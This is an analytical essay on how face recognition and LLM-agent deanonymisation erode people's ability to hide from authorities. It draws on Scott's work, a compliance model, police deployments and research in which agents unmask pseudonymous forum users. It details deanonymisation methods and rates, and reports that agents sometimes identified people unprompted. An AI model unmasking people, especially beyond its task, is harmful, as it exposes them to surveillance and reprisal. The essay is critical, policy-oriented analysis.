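# Whether capable AI removes ordinary people's ability to hide, evade or refuse

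## How hiding, evading and refusing limit the powerful

People who cannot vote out, sue or overthrow those above them have usually found other ways to limit what rulers, landlords and employers take from them. They act anonymously, slip away before the recruiting officer arrives, hand over less grain than they owe, or work slowly and badly. These methods need no organisation and leave few traces in official records. They work only when those in charge don't know everything people do, and when subordinates cannot or will not enforce every order. Artificial intelligence (AI) affects both conditions. Software can now recognise people by their faces, movements and writing, and it can do part of the work of the clerks, guards and inspectors who enforce orders.

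*Hiding* means acting without being identified. In the "Captain Swing" disturbances of the 1830s, English farm labourers came at night, in disguise, to demand the destruction of threshing machines, and the farmers could not tell which labourers had made the demand. *Evading* means escaping a demand or penalty by flight, concealment or partial compliance. The historian Armstead Robinson estimated that as many as 250,000 people deserted the Confederate army or avoided conscription during the American Civil War. *Refusing* means declining to obey or cooperate, openly or by delay. Enslaved people in the same war shirked and disobeyed so widely that, together with those who fled, they deprived the Confederacy of food and revenue it needed to fight. *Everyday Forms of Resistance* (1989), by the political scientist James C. Scott, discusses all of these cases. An *exit option* is any realistic way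 of escaping an authority's demands, including emigration as well as hiding, evading and refusing.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The term "exit" comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A dissatisfied customer, member or citizen can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Hirschman treated exit as generally requiring no sacrifice unless loyalty, an attachment to the firm or country, holds the person back. Voice typically takes time, effort and sometimes money.

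*Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman, 1978) describes how people can restrain their rulers by leaving or by moving their wealth abroad. Among the Nambikuara of central Brazil, families who found a chief too demanding joined another band, and large centralised states did not form where leaving stayed that easy. Montesquieu saw a similar restraint in eighteenth-century Europe, where merchants could move wealth abroad without a trace using bills of exchange, which were paper orders to pay. A king who could neither find nor seize a fortune had to govern more sensibly to benefit from it.

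Exit can also help a ruler. The emigrants who left Europe in the nineteenth century included many actual or potential socialists and revolutionaries, and a study of Italy before the First World War, which Hirschman cites, found that the socialist vote and emigration moved in opposite directions. Governments react only when departures begin to harm them, and they do not all react alike. Ireland, alarmed by emigration in the 1950s, adopted a national economic plan in 1958 to give people reasons to stay. East Germany faced a comparable outflow and built the Berlin Wall in 1961. So the threat of departure improves a government's conduct only while stopping people from leaving is harder than making the country more attractive.

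### Resistance that avoids notice

Many people have had neither exit nor voice, a condition that Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* calls a sign of oppression. Scott spent much of his career studying what such people do instead. From 1978 to 1980 he studied a rice-growing village of about seventy households in Kedah, Malaysia, and gave the village the false name Sedaka. His *Weapons of the Weak* (1985) lists the ordinary tools of people in that position: foot-dragging, false compliance, pilfering, feigned ignorance, slander, arson and sabotage. These need little planning and avoid open confrontation. Peasant revolts are rare and mostly end in massacre, so he guessed that the quiet methods achieve more over the long run.

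Malaysian farmers used these methods against the Islamic tithe, which is a tenth of the gross harvest. After 1960 the provincial authorities made registration and payment compulsory. Farmers did not riot or petition, but they declined to register their land, understated their acreage, delivered less than they owed even on the false figure, and handed over damp rice mixed with straw and stones. In a local sample that Scott thought probably representative, deliveries averaged less than a fifth of the legal amount, or under 2 per cent of the crop. The authorities could have collected more by prosecuting thousands of farmers, raising penalties and hiring more enforcers, but the ruling party needed rural Muslim votes. Concealment and the farmers' political weight therefore both kept payments low, and their effects cannot be separated using these figures.

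Hungarian peasants under forced crop deliveries kept an estimated 1.3 million acres of arable land off the records by 1954. Local officials helped, since a smaller quota was easier to fill. But the state punished resistance severely, and by 1953 it had imprisoned or interned more than a fifth of the village population. Soviet farmers who hid, sold or destroyed their produce in 1929 and 1930 fared far worse. Stalin responded with full collectivisation, and the deportations, executions and famine that followed killed ten million people, by an estimate Scott considers conservative. Quiet resistance restrains a government that wants to avoid the damage of crushing it, but it gave little protection against one prepared to ruin its own countryside.

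Some historians doubt that pilfering and shirking count as resistance. Scott places Eric Hobsbawm and Eugene Genovese among those who regard them as coping, meaning individual, self-interested acts that have no revolutionary effect and tacitly accept the existing order. He replies that poachers depend on the cooperation of neighbours who decline to testify, and that open defiance was often suicidal. Anyone who counts only open defiance may end up measuring how harsh the repression is. But a passage from his 1985 book, reproduced in *Revisiting Scott's (1985) Weapons of the Weak*, warns against romanticising these weapons, which are unlikely to do more than "marginally affect" exploitation. Events in Sedaka support this view, since combine harvesters arrived there in 1976 and eliminated two-thirds of the wage-earning opportunities of smallholders and landless labourers.

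### Legibility, and the case against hiding from the state

Scott uses *legibility* to mean how far those who govern can see, count and record a population. His *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes premodern governments as partly blind because they knew little about their subjects' wealth, harvests, whereabouts or even identities. Over several centuries, officials imposed permanent surnames, standard measures, land registers and censuses. Local names had worked well enough for neighbours, but official names let a stranger identify the right person without local knowledge, as Scott explains in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010).

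The same records can serve opposite purposes. If a government knows little about its people, they escape income tax but also miss out on universal vaccination. In May 1941 the statistics office of Amsterdam, under Nazi occupation, produced a map on which each dot stood for ten Jews. Its staff drew on compulsory self-registration, the business registry and an unusually complete population registry. The occupiers used the map and lists of residents to round up the city's Jews, and eventually deported 65,000 of them. Scott argues that officials could in principle have used the same information to feed them.

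Some people moved beyond the reach of such records. Scott's *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009) concerns the highlands of Southeast Asia and south-west China, which he called Zomia. The writer Dan Wang, interviewed in Statecraft's *The James C. Scott Memorial Episode* (2026), summarises Scott's argument that people fled to the hills to escape taxes, conscription and war because officials could not easily follow. The crops they grew also helped them avoid tax. Rice grows in plain view and ripens in a short season, so an assessor knows what to take and when to come. Cassava and sweet potatoes grow underground, so a farmer can claim a poor harvest and dig them up later. Scott accepted that all-weather roads and helicopters have since given the state access to much of the highlands, so technology has removed a means of escape before.

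The main objection to Scott is that distant rulers are often not the worst ones. The economist Brad DeLong argues this in Cato Unbound's *Perhaps. And Sometimes* (2010), using a case from the late Roman Empire. In 542 the emperor Justinian complained that landlords were hiring away his soldiers as private enforcers. A tenant named Anoup, whose cattle had died and who owed 15 gold coins, wrote to the great landowner Flavius Apion begging for mercy and calling himself a slave, though he was not one. Anoup was in his landlord's power because the emperor could not see what happened in the countryside. But Apion had also headed Justinian's bureaucracy, so better records might not have saved Anoup. DeLong concludes that local opacity "perhaps" and "sometimes" protects ordinary people. The objection is sound but limited, and Scott himself called the state the ground of both freedom and unfreedom.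 How much an exit option helps a person depends on which power they most need to escape.

### A minimal model of compliance

A simple inequality shows why information matters so much. Suppose an authority demands an amount *t*. Someone who evades pays *c*, the cost of evading (a forged paper, a night's walk, a hidden plot), and with probability *p* the authority catches the evader and imposes a penalty *F*. A person who cares only about expected cost meets the demand if

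*t* ≤ *pF* + *c*.

Let *F* be 5,000 and *c* be 50. If the authority catches 2 per cent of evaders, the largest demand it can enforce is 0.02 × 5,000 + 50 = 150. If it catches 90 per cent, the limit rises to 0.9 × 5,000 + 50 = 4,550, so the authority can take about thirty times as much under the same law and penalty. If it also collects the original demand from those it catches, the condition becomes *t* ≤ (*pF* + *c*)/(1 − *p*), and the two limits rise to about 153 and 45,500.

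An authority with poor information can try harsher penalties instead. To enforce a demand of 4,550 at a 2 per cent detection rate, it would need a penalty of 225,000, more than most people could ever pay. Eighteenth-century English landowners and the crown faced this problem with poachers, who were many and scattered through large forests. Parliament responded by raising *F* to the maximum and applying it to hiding itself. The Black Act made it a capital offence merely to be in the woods in disguise.

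The probability *p* also depends on how many other people evade. If officials can pursue only 100 cases a year, 5,000 evaders each face a 2 per cent risk, while 125 evaders each face 80 per cent. Scott found that Hungarian peasants knew widespread evasion lowered the risk to each of them. This protection depends on a shortage of enforcers, so a system that could handle the five-thousandth case as easily as the first would remove it.

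The inequality leaves out a good deal:

- **Revolt.** People pressed to the limit may stop calculating one demand at a time and rise against the authority that makes them all.
- **Lost output.** Collectivisation gave the Soviet state control of the harvest and ruined production. Workers who follow every rule to the letter can nearly halt a factory, because production relies on improvisations that no rulebook contains.
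- **Legitimacy.** Most of the Malaysian villagers who cheated the official tithe still gave grain voluntarily to poor relatives, neighbours and religious teachers. They resented the unfairness of the levy more than the loss of the rice.
- **Error.** If the authority wrongly punishes a share *q* of those who comply, obedience buys less safety, and the condition becomes *t* ≤ (*p* − *q*)*F* + *c*. With *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.1, the enforceable demand falls from 4,550 to 4,050.

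A company can hold vast records and still misread many of the people in them. Rinehart (2024), in *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech*, cites a 2019 Pew survey in which 27 per cent of Facebook users said the company's advertising categories misrepresented them, and another 11 per cent had no category. Those figures are old, and guessing someone's tastes is a different task from establishing who they are.

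### Practical obscurity

Much of what keeps *p* low is *practical obscurity*, rather than secrecy or law. This is the protection people have when somebody could find or link information about them but the search would take too much work. The US Supreme Court used the phrase in 1989, when it let the FBI withhold a summary of a man's criminal history even though the entries came from public records scattered among courthouses and police stations. Two centuries earlier, in a passage that Hirschman quotes, Adam Smith observed that anyone can find out how much land a man owns, while his capital is almost always a secret. Discovering it would take such prying into private affairs "as no people could support", so governments settled for loose estimates. No legislature has to vote to remove this protection, because it shrinks whenever searching gets easier.

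Smith's example is about people with capital, and the inequality applies to them as well as to the poor. In Kedah in 1916, a British official complained that large landholders were using false names to obtain several small land grants each. Landowners threatened with land reform have spread their titles among other people and bribed officials. Hirschman thought capital flight had become a serious threat to reform by his day, because the rich could use it to punish governments that tried to tax them. Low detection also helps people who commit violence. English poachers beat gamekeepers, burned their cottages and occasionally killed them, and Scott's list of everyday resistance includes surreptitious assault and murder. A higher probability of detection, *p*, would have protected those gamekeepers. Any argument for preserving exit options has to count what tax cheats and violent criminals gain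 from them.

### From identification to penalty

To stop people from hiding, evading or refusing, an authority must identify the person, link that person to an act, an address or an account, and impose a penalty that hurts. It also needs someone or something to carry out each step. Historically, authorities failed at many of these steps. Neighbours kept silent, records lay in different offices, courts could not try thousands of farmers, frightened gamekeepers stopped patrolling, and Chinese team leaders underreported the harvest to protect their own villages.

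*Seeing Like a Data Structure* describes how officials once had to make society legible by hand, whereas AI tools can now assemble a rough picture of it from raw data and other automated tools can act on that picture. The picture may be wrong, and the person nominally in charge may not understand it. In the Statecraft interview, the host imagines this leading to a state that can perfectly enforce even the law against jaywalking.

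In the model, the chance of a penalty depends heavily on the weakest step. Suppose a system identifies 95 per cent of evaders, links 90 per cent of those to the right record, and penalises only 30 per cent of those linked, because the remaining cases wait for staff who are overworked or unwilling. The overall chance of a penalty is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 26 per cent, and with the earlier values of *F* and *c* the enforceable demand is about 1,330. If machines raise the share of linked evaders who are penalised to 95 per cent, the demand rises to about 4,110, even with no improvement in face recognition.

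## Identifying people by face and body

Police have filmed streets for decades, but most people in the footage stayed anonymous because officers who did not know them had no practical way to find their names. Face recognition software finds a name by comparing a face with stored photographs. Given a good picture, the best software can now pick one person out of millions. It does much worse with poor pictures and cannot identify anyone whose photograph is not in the database.

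### How a face search works

A search starts with a camera image, called the probe. Software locates the face, then rotates and scales it to a standard position. A neural network, a program trained on examples, converts the face into a list of numbers called a template. During training, developers show it pairs of photographs and adjust tens of millions of settings so that two pictures of one person produce similar numbers and pictures of different people do not. The finished network also works on people who were not in the training photographs, as the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, explains in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

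The system then compares the probe's template with each template in a database, known as the gallery, and gives each pair a similarity score. The operator chooses a threshold, and the software reports a match when a score exceeds it. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more of the people sought. The American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of the US Congress through Amazon's software, which wrongly matched 28 members to mugshots. The group had used the default threshold of 80 per cent, and Amazon replied that its documentation recommended 99 per cent for police work.

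Investigators often search without a similarity threshold. They ask for a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps eight, and examine each one. In *FACE RECOGNITION* (2026), Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests commercial algorithms, points out that such a search always produces candidates. If the culprit is not in the gallery, all eight are innocent. An investigator who does use a threshold can also lower it until names appear. In Grother's illustration, a search returns nothing at a threshold of 45 but two leads at 42.

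A person is then supposed to catch the mistakes. NIST (2019) found that in at least 5 per cent of images, the scores for true and false matches were too close to separate, so a person had to decide. But people are bad at comparing strangers' faces, particularly when tired, rushed or untrained, and algorithms now do it better. People are still better at recognising faces they know well, telling twins apart, and ruling someone out by a small feature that only one picture shows. If the reviewer accepts the match, an officer decides whether to stop the person.

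### Who is exposed to which kind of search

A *one-to-one* check compares a face with a single claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks or a border gate matches a traveller to a passport. It can detect an impostor but can't identify a stranger, so police do that with *one-to-many* searches, which compare one face with many. Who these searches affect depends on how police run them.

With a live watchlist, cameras capture everyone who walks past, and software compares each face with those of a few hundred or a few thousand wanted people. Someone who is not on the list may be flagged by mistake but otherwise stays anonymous. In a retrospective search, an investigator compares a face from recorded footage with a large gallery of police, passport or driving-licence photographs. This can identify almost anyone with an official photograph, long after the event, including people whom nobody suspected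 at the time. With a handheld scan, an officer photographs a person in the street and searches for the face on the spot. This mainly affects people who would otherwise withhold their name or give a false one.

### Why the size of the database matters

Each comparison between two different people carries a small chance, *f*, of a false match. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that a search of *N* people produces at least one false match is

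1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

If the false match rate per comparison, *f*, is one in a million, a search has about a 1 per cent chance of producing at least one false match in a gallery of 10,000 people and a 63 per cent chance in a gallery of 1,000,000. In a gallery of 12 million, a search would produce 12 false matches on average.

A short watchlist can still cause many false alarms if enough people are checked against it. Grother gives the example of a casino that checks 10,000 visitors a day against a list of 500 known cheats. With the same *f*, each visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match, so staff would have to deal with about five false matches a day.

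In practice, the comparisons are not fully independent, because relatives look alike and the software is more likely to falsely match two people of the same sex, age and ancestry. It often matches identical twins, who make up about 0.7 per cent of Americans, as one person.

Better algorithms have pushed *f* far below one in a million for good photographs. In NIST results from early 2025, summarised by FAS, the best system searched a gallery of 1.6 million mugshots and made a false match in about one search in 300, while missing only one in 2,000 of the people who were in the gallery. By the formula above, that is an *f* of about one in 500 million. Some algorithms also keep the rate of false matches per search roughly constant as the gallery grows.

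Investigators can also reduce *N*, the number of people searched. Suppose the false match rate, *f*, is one in a million. A search of 12 million drivers will almost certainly produce at least one false match. If phone or ticket records show that the suspect was one of 20,000 people at a railway station, searching only those people reduces the risk to 2 per cent. A mediocre face search and a vague location can therefore identify someone together when neither could alone.

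### Accuracy in NIST's tests

Companies submit algorithms to NIST voluntarily, and the error rates it measures have roughly halved every two years over several decades. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor based in France, announced that it came first in mugshot search in the August 2026 results, including a test with a gallery of 12 million people. It also reported more than 40 per cent fewer errors on visa and border photographs than its 2025 entry.

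Face recognition software can now match pictures that earlier versions could not. Grother tested two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly. Grother also placed a personal portrait from 2004 in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for it using later pictures of the same person. Algorithms from about 2023 could find it from a photograph in sunglasses, and by 2026 they could find it from one in full profile. Only a few very poor pictures still failed. One person's photographs can't establish how often such searches succeed, but turning away from a camera clearly offers less protection than it did.

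Most published error rates come from conditions much easier than surveillance. NIST's *FACE RECOGNITION VENDOR TEST* (2020) attributed its low error rates to mostly excellent mugshots, taken of cooperative people with an attendant present. FAS reports that the best mugshot system missed about one person in 30 when matching pictures from a self-service kiosk to visa photographs, compared with one in 500 for mugshots. Surveillance footage is even harder to match. Nobody has a large collection of it with known identities and demographic details, so error rates on it, and how they differ between groups, remain poorly measured.

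When an image is poor, the culprit may escape and somebody else may get the blame. Grother found that a face only 32 pixels by 24 could score highly against a stranger's photograph, and that turning the head increased both false matches and misses.

An old photograph is least reliable for identifying people who were young when it was taken. In a test using border photographs, a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm failed to find 15.5 per cent of women and 22.3 per cent of men whose stored picture dated from their early teens, ten years before. Other algorithms did much better, and accuracy was highest for people between 30 and 60. Masks hide much of what the software compares. Apple puts the chance that a random stranger could unlock a phone with Face ID at less than one in a million. It warns that the chance is higher for lookalike siblings and young children, and higher still if the owner uses the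 feature with a mask.

NIST finds fairly small differences between demographic groups in how often software misses a true match, but very large differences in how often it makes a false match. The top algorithm of March 2025 falsely matched Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 about once in 15,000 comparisons, and West African women over 65 about once in 50. FAS calculates that, across the ten best systems, false matches were on average 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as common for women as for men.

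These ratios are uncertain because small groups give noisy estimates, cameras differ between countries, and a visa photograph filed under the wrong name counts as a false match. The chief scientist of one leading company told FAS that the gap between racial groups in practice is a factor of about 1.5. Some vendors' gaps have narrowed since 2018 while others' have widened, which suggests that design choices matter and that buyers could insist on smaller gaps.

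The make-up of the gallery can magnify a gap between groups. Grother imagines a gallery of 20,000 people from a group with an *f* of one in 100,000 and 80,000 from a group with an *f* of one in 10 million, where false matches occur only within each group. A thousand searches for people from each group would produce about 200 false matches in the smaller group and 8 in the larger. If police records over-represent a minority and the software also confuses its members more often, both factors increase the number of false matches they face.

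### Iris, voice and gait

Iris recognition compares the patterned ring around the pupil, and NIST tests it in one-to-many searches, as it does face recognition. Usable images are hard to capture outside a controlled setting because reflections and distance spoil them and brown eyes need near-infrared light. Few databases hold iris images to compare against. The method is far better suited to border posts and enrolment offices, where a person stands still in front of a special camera, than to streets.

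NIST tests voice recognition as a one-to-one task, which is easier than finding an unknown speaker among millions. Gait recognition uses a walking person's outline and rhythm, so in principle it can work from behind or at a distance where the face is useless. But shoes, heavy bags and injuries change how people walk, and laboratory recordings contain less of that variation than a street does. Passport offices also do not collect gait samples, so an investigator can use gait mainly to follow an unnamed person from camera to camera until a face, a card payment or a phone identifies them.

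### Live cameras in Britain

The Metropolitan Police mounted live facial recognition cameras on lampposts and other street fixtures in Croydon, south London, for a six-month pilot. It planned to install more in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026 (SC Media, *London police to expand live facial recognition use*, 2026). London's rail police spent £320,000 on their own trial (Liang, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, 2026). Cambridgeshire Police first used the technology in Peterborough and have defended doing so (Elworthy, *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough*, 2026). *ALL YOUR FACES ARE BELONG TO US* (McMillan, 2026) gives the number of alerts. Police in Norwich used the technology on 21 November 2026 (Greatest Hits Radio, *Live Facial Recognition technology deployed in Norwich police operation*). The Norwich Evening News reported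 the result, as cited in the daily surveillance digest Crow's Nest (*Norwich police used live facial recognition*, 2026).

| Deployment | People or faces scanned | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croydon, six months | over 470,000 | 173 arrests | SC Media |
| London rail trial | over 500,000 | one false match, no arrests directly from the system | Liang |
| Peterborough, two six-hour operations | 56,534 | ten alerts, nine confirmed | McMillan |
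| Norwich, first operation | over 7,000 | no matches | Crow's Nest |

In Peterborough the watchlists held 579 and 577 people, and the software made about 33 million comparisons. Officers confirmed all but one of its alerts, a precision of 90 per cent. The estimate of *f* is therefore roughly one in 33 million, but a single error is too few to establish the rate with any confidence.

Norwich's lack of matches could be due to chance. Peterborough had about one alert for every 5,650 faces. At that rate, 7,000 passers-by would produce an average of 1.2 alerts, and nearly three operations in ten would produce none. The contrast between Croydon and the railway is harder to explain by chance, since similar numbers of people produced 173 arrests in one place and none in the other. Different watchlists and locations may account for it.

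These counts show that false alarms can be rare on ordinary streets when the watchlist is short. They do not give the recall, because nobody knows how many wanted people passed the cameras unrecognised or chose another route. So they cannot be used to estimate *p*, the probability of detection on which the earlier model of compliance depends.

Anonymity depends just as much on what police do with the faces of people who are not on the watchlist. Cambridgeshire Police's system automatically deletes the images and templates of people who trigger no alert, and the force deletes images linked to an alert within 24 hours. Under those rules, the cameras leave no record that investigators could later search for someone who was not on the watchlist that day. This protection comes from policy, and the same cameras could operate without it.

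### Searching stored images

Hong Kong police announced in November 2026 that they would add face recognition to the city's camera network. According to Crow's Nest's *Hong Kong Police will add AI facial…* (2026), which summarises local reports, searches will need an inspector's approval, and police will keep data for up to 180 days and intend to link cameras in shopping malls. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, gives a target of 60,000 cameras by 2028. If the stored data include footage, an officer who becomes interested in somebody in June could look for that person's movements since the previous December. An inspector's approval is a weak safeguard against a government that wants such searches, since the inspector belongs to the same police force.

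Police elsewhere already search stored photographs on a large scale. Face recognition led to 2,878 arrests by New York's police in their first five years of using it, according to FAS. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a software vendor, says inspectors in Britain reported on 291,341 police face searches. Police in New Delhi have also used the technology to identify almost 3,000 missing children, a use few people would want to give up.

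### Handheld scans and the right to decline

In November 2026 the Metropolitan Police began a six-month trial in which 100 officers can photograph suspects with a mobile phone and search a database of one million custody images. The officers do not need consent, according to a report in The Independent summarised in Crow's Nest's *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026). Two campaign groups responded: Privacy International (2026) highlighted officers' new ability to identify people on the spot, and Big Brother Watch (2026) called the scans intrusive.

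The larger database makes false matches more likely. If *f* were one in a million, 63 per cent of scans of people not in the database would produce a false match. At the rate implied by the Peterborough operations, about 3 per cent would. A close photograph of a person standing still should give more accurate results than a passing face in a crowd, but the result depends on the threshold the police choose. People can still withhold their names if their pictures are not among the custody images, because a scan should then produce no match, but anyone with a custody photograph largely loses that option.

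US immigration officers use a comparable phone app, Mobile Fortify. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) does not let people decline the scan, according to a Department of Homeland Security document reported by the news site 404 Media in 2025. ICE uses face recognition to determine people's immigration status, and FAS warns that a false match could lead to the wrongful detention or deportation of a US citizen. By contrast, US citizens entering the country can decline face recognition, and the government deletes their photographs after 12 hours. Non-citizens must take part, and the government keeps their photographs for 75 years.

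People who cannot decline a face scan on the street lose an old way of hiding who they are, which is to give a false name. Officers have always been able to demand a name, but checking whether it was true took time. A face search can identify someone without their cooperation if the officer has a usable photograph and the database contains that person's face.

### Wrongful arrests

By March 2026, police in the United States had arrested the wrong person after a face recognition error in at least nine documented cases. Most of the victims were Black. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin for assault after running a search on a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, though they had no corroborating evidence. He spent 17 months in jail and needed two years to clear his name. Police detained Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although footage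 showed that the suspect was not pregnant. A white grandmother in Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, where she had never been, and lost her home because she could not pay her bills. Britain has had at least one such case, which Big Brother Watch cited when it urged the Metropolitan Police to stop using live face recognition.

Police could have stopped these cases, which began with software errors. FAS describes officers running searches on pictures too poor to identify anyone and prompting witnesses to confirm the result. When a witness picks the software's candidate from a line-up, that is weaker evidence than it seems, because the software selected that person for looking like the culprit.

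The problem is worse when the culprit is missing from the gallery. Suppose police run 1,000 searches and the culprit is in the gallery in half of them. If the system and its reviewers identify the culprit in 90 per cent of those 500 searches, they produce 450 correct leads. If reviewers accept an innocent lookalike in 10 per cent of the other 500, they add 50 wrong leads, so one lead in ten points to an innocent person. Police can remove most of the danger to innocent people by requiring independent evidence, such as proof that the suspect was in the area, before making an arrest.

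Nine cases are few compared with the thousands of arrests that began with a face search, but nine is a minimum, because a case is counted only if somebody discovers both that the suspect was innocent and that software supplied the name. In the model of compliance, these arrests count toward *q*, the share of law-abiding people whom an authority wrongly punishes. NIST's results suggest that *q* is higher for Black people and for women wherever police act on a match alone, so obeying the law protects them less from punishment than it protects white men.

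## Identifying people by movement, habits and writing

People who keep their faces away from cameras still leave records of where they went, what they watched and what they wrote. *Behavioural identification* means recognising someone by patterns in these records. A combination of facts can be unique to one person even when thousands of people share each fact. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, date of birth and sex together single out 87 per cent of the US population, as Lermen, Paleka and colleagues recount in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots.

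### Why four places and times are enough

Suppose a city has a million residents, and each record of a person's movements, such as "near the central station at 8 a.m. on Monday", fits one resident in a hundred. If the records are independent, the number of residents who fit all of them by coincidence is about

*N* × *s*^*k*,

where *N* is the population, *s* is the share of people who fit each record and *k* is the number of records. One record fits 10,000 people, two fit 100, three fit one, and four fit 0.01. Anyone who knows four of a person's places and times can therefore be almost sure that only one trail contains them all.

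Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found in 2013 that four points, each a place and a time, singled out 95 per cent of the people in a mobile phone dataset, even though people who live or work together have many records in common. Removing the names from such data therefore protects people very little. A colleague who remembers seeing someone at four places and times could pick out that person's trail, then see which clinic they visited or which meeting they attended.

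Phones and cars generate location records all day. A phone stays in contact with nearby masts so that calls can reach it, and the network operator can log which mast it used and when. Apps may also record the phone's GPS position, which is far more precise. A number-plate reader photographs each passing vehicle, converts the plate into text and stores it with the time and the camera's location.

A vehicle register links a number plate to its registered keeper, who may not be the driver. A phone contract names a subscriber, and even an unregistered phone is usually at its owner's home overnight. Both kinds of record have gaps. One phone mast may serve a wide rural area, a plate reader covers only its own stretch of road, and people can lend a car or leave a phone behind.

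### Matching tastes and habits

Netflix once published a large set of its customers' film ratings, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that a handful of film preferences could link these records to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Linking an anonymous or pseudonymous record to a real person, or to that person's other accounts, is called *deanonymisation*.

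Their method scores two records by the films they agree on. Obscure films count for more, because two strangers are much more likely to have both watched a blockbuster. In a version that Lermen and colleagues built for comparison, a trait that *c* people have gets a weight of 1/log(1 + *c*), so a trait found in 10 people counts almost four times as much as one found in 10,000. The program names the best candidate only if its score is well above the runner-up's.

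The Netflix method needs data in a fixed format, such as star ratings with dates, and forum posts rarely have one. Until recently, somebody had to read the posts and follow up the clues. This was worth doing only for important targets, so practical obscurity protected most pseudonymous accounts.

Robin Staab and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models can infer a writer's location, occupation and income from text with high accuracy. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, describe AutoProfiler, a system of four cooperating programs that infers such attributes from an account's posts. According to Lermen and colleagues, it is right 85 to 92 per cent of the time. The more posts AutoProfiler had, the more it inferred and the greater the risk of identification. Even without a name, an age and a job title may be enough to identify someone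 in a small workplace.

Language models have also improved on the original attack. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the Netflix exercise with LLM agents, programs that use a language model to choose and carry out a series of steps. When given the least information about each person, the agents recovered 79.2 per cent of identities, compared with 56.0 per cent for the older matching method. In other tests, agents sometimes linked records to individuals when nobody had asked them to identify anyone.

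### An agent that searches the web

Lermen and colleagues tested whether an agent could find the real name behind an account, starting from its posts. They needed to know the users' identities to score the test, so they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, account handles and links. The agent then searched the web for the person the summary described.

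It named 226 of the 338 correctly and 25 wrongly, and made no identification in nearly all the other cases. Its *precision*, the share of its guesses that were right, was 90 per cent, and its *recall*, the share of findable people it named correctly, was 67 per cent. Each search cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might have needed hours.

The agent did less well on two small groups of Reddit users. It identified 13 of 25 academics, at 72 per cent precision, and 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice, at 90 per cent precision. Many of the career posts discussed software jobs without mentioning an employer or project that would distinguish the writer.

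The AI company Anthropic published 125 partly redacted interviews about how scientists use AI. Some of the scientists were supposed to be anonymous, but Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 interviews to particular scientific works. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 interviews in which the scientists discussed their past research, and their agent named 11 people. The researchers judged nine of the names correct and rejected two because details in the transcript contradicted them. They had no confirmed identities to check against, so even the nine are uncertain.

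These interviews show that redaction is weak because it removes names but leaves the description of someone's work. According to *AgentDoxx* (2026), earlier evaluations tested redaction only against language models without web search, which are much weaker attackers than the agents in these experiments.

### Searching tens of thousands of accounts

For larger tests, Lermen and colleagues replaced the agent with a fixed four-stage process. In the *extract* stage, a language model lists facts from a person's posts that could help identify them, such as places, jobs and interests. In the *search* stage, software turns each list into a numerical template, as in a face search, and finds the most similar candidates. In the *reason* stage, a more capable model compares these candidates with the target and picks one or none. In the *calibrate* stage, the system ranks its proposed matches by confidence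 and sets a cut-off, like the threshold in face recognition, so that it reports only the strongest.

One test involved matching 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. An employer trying to find a named worker's pseudonymous account would face the same task. At 99 per cent precision, the older, Netflix-style method found 0.1 per cent of the people. The search stage alone found 4.4 per cent, and adding the reasoning stage raised that to 45.1 per cent. The paper's analysis of database size gives 33.0 per cent for the same precision and number of accounts, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Either figure is hundreds of times higher than the older method's.

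Adding more candidates did surprisingly little to protect people. At 90 per cent precision, recall fell from 68.3 per cent with 1,000 candidates to 55.2 per cent with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to these results, with *N* as the number of candidates:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀ *N*.

Recall falls by about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of accounts searched. If that trend continued, recall would be about 45 per cent among a million accounts and 27 per cent among 100 million. The measurements stop at 89,000 accounts, so both figures are guesses.

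People who abandon an account and open another may also still be identifiable. Lermen and colleagues split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later set, discarded a year of comments in between, and mixed the later sets with those of 5,000 other people. The system still matched about a third of the users at 99 per cent precision. But these users had at least 100 comments on each side of the gap and no reason to change how they wrote. Someone who opens a new account to hide might post less and avoid old subjects.

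The method performed poorly when it used only people's comments on films. Lermen and colleagues tested it on 9,781 Reddit users who had posted in the site's main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones. They treated each user's posts in the main forum as one account and those in the smaller forums as another.

| Films discussed in both places | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
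|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |
| All users | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |

Even these low figures overstate how well the method works, because the researchers left out anyone who had no film in common between the two sets. A few opinions about films usually don't identify anyone, but many together can, as with places and times. Most people in this test had not supplied enough of them.

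### People who are actually hiding

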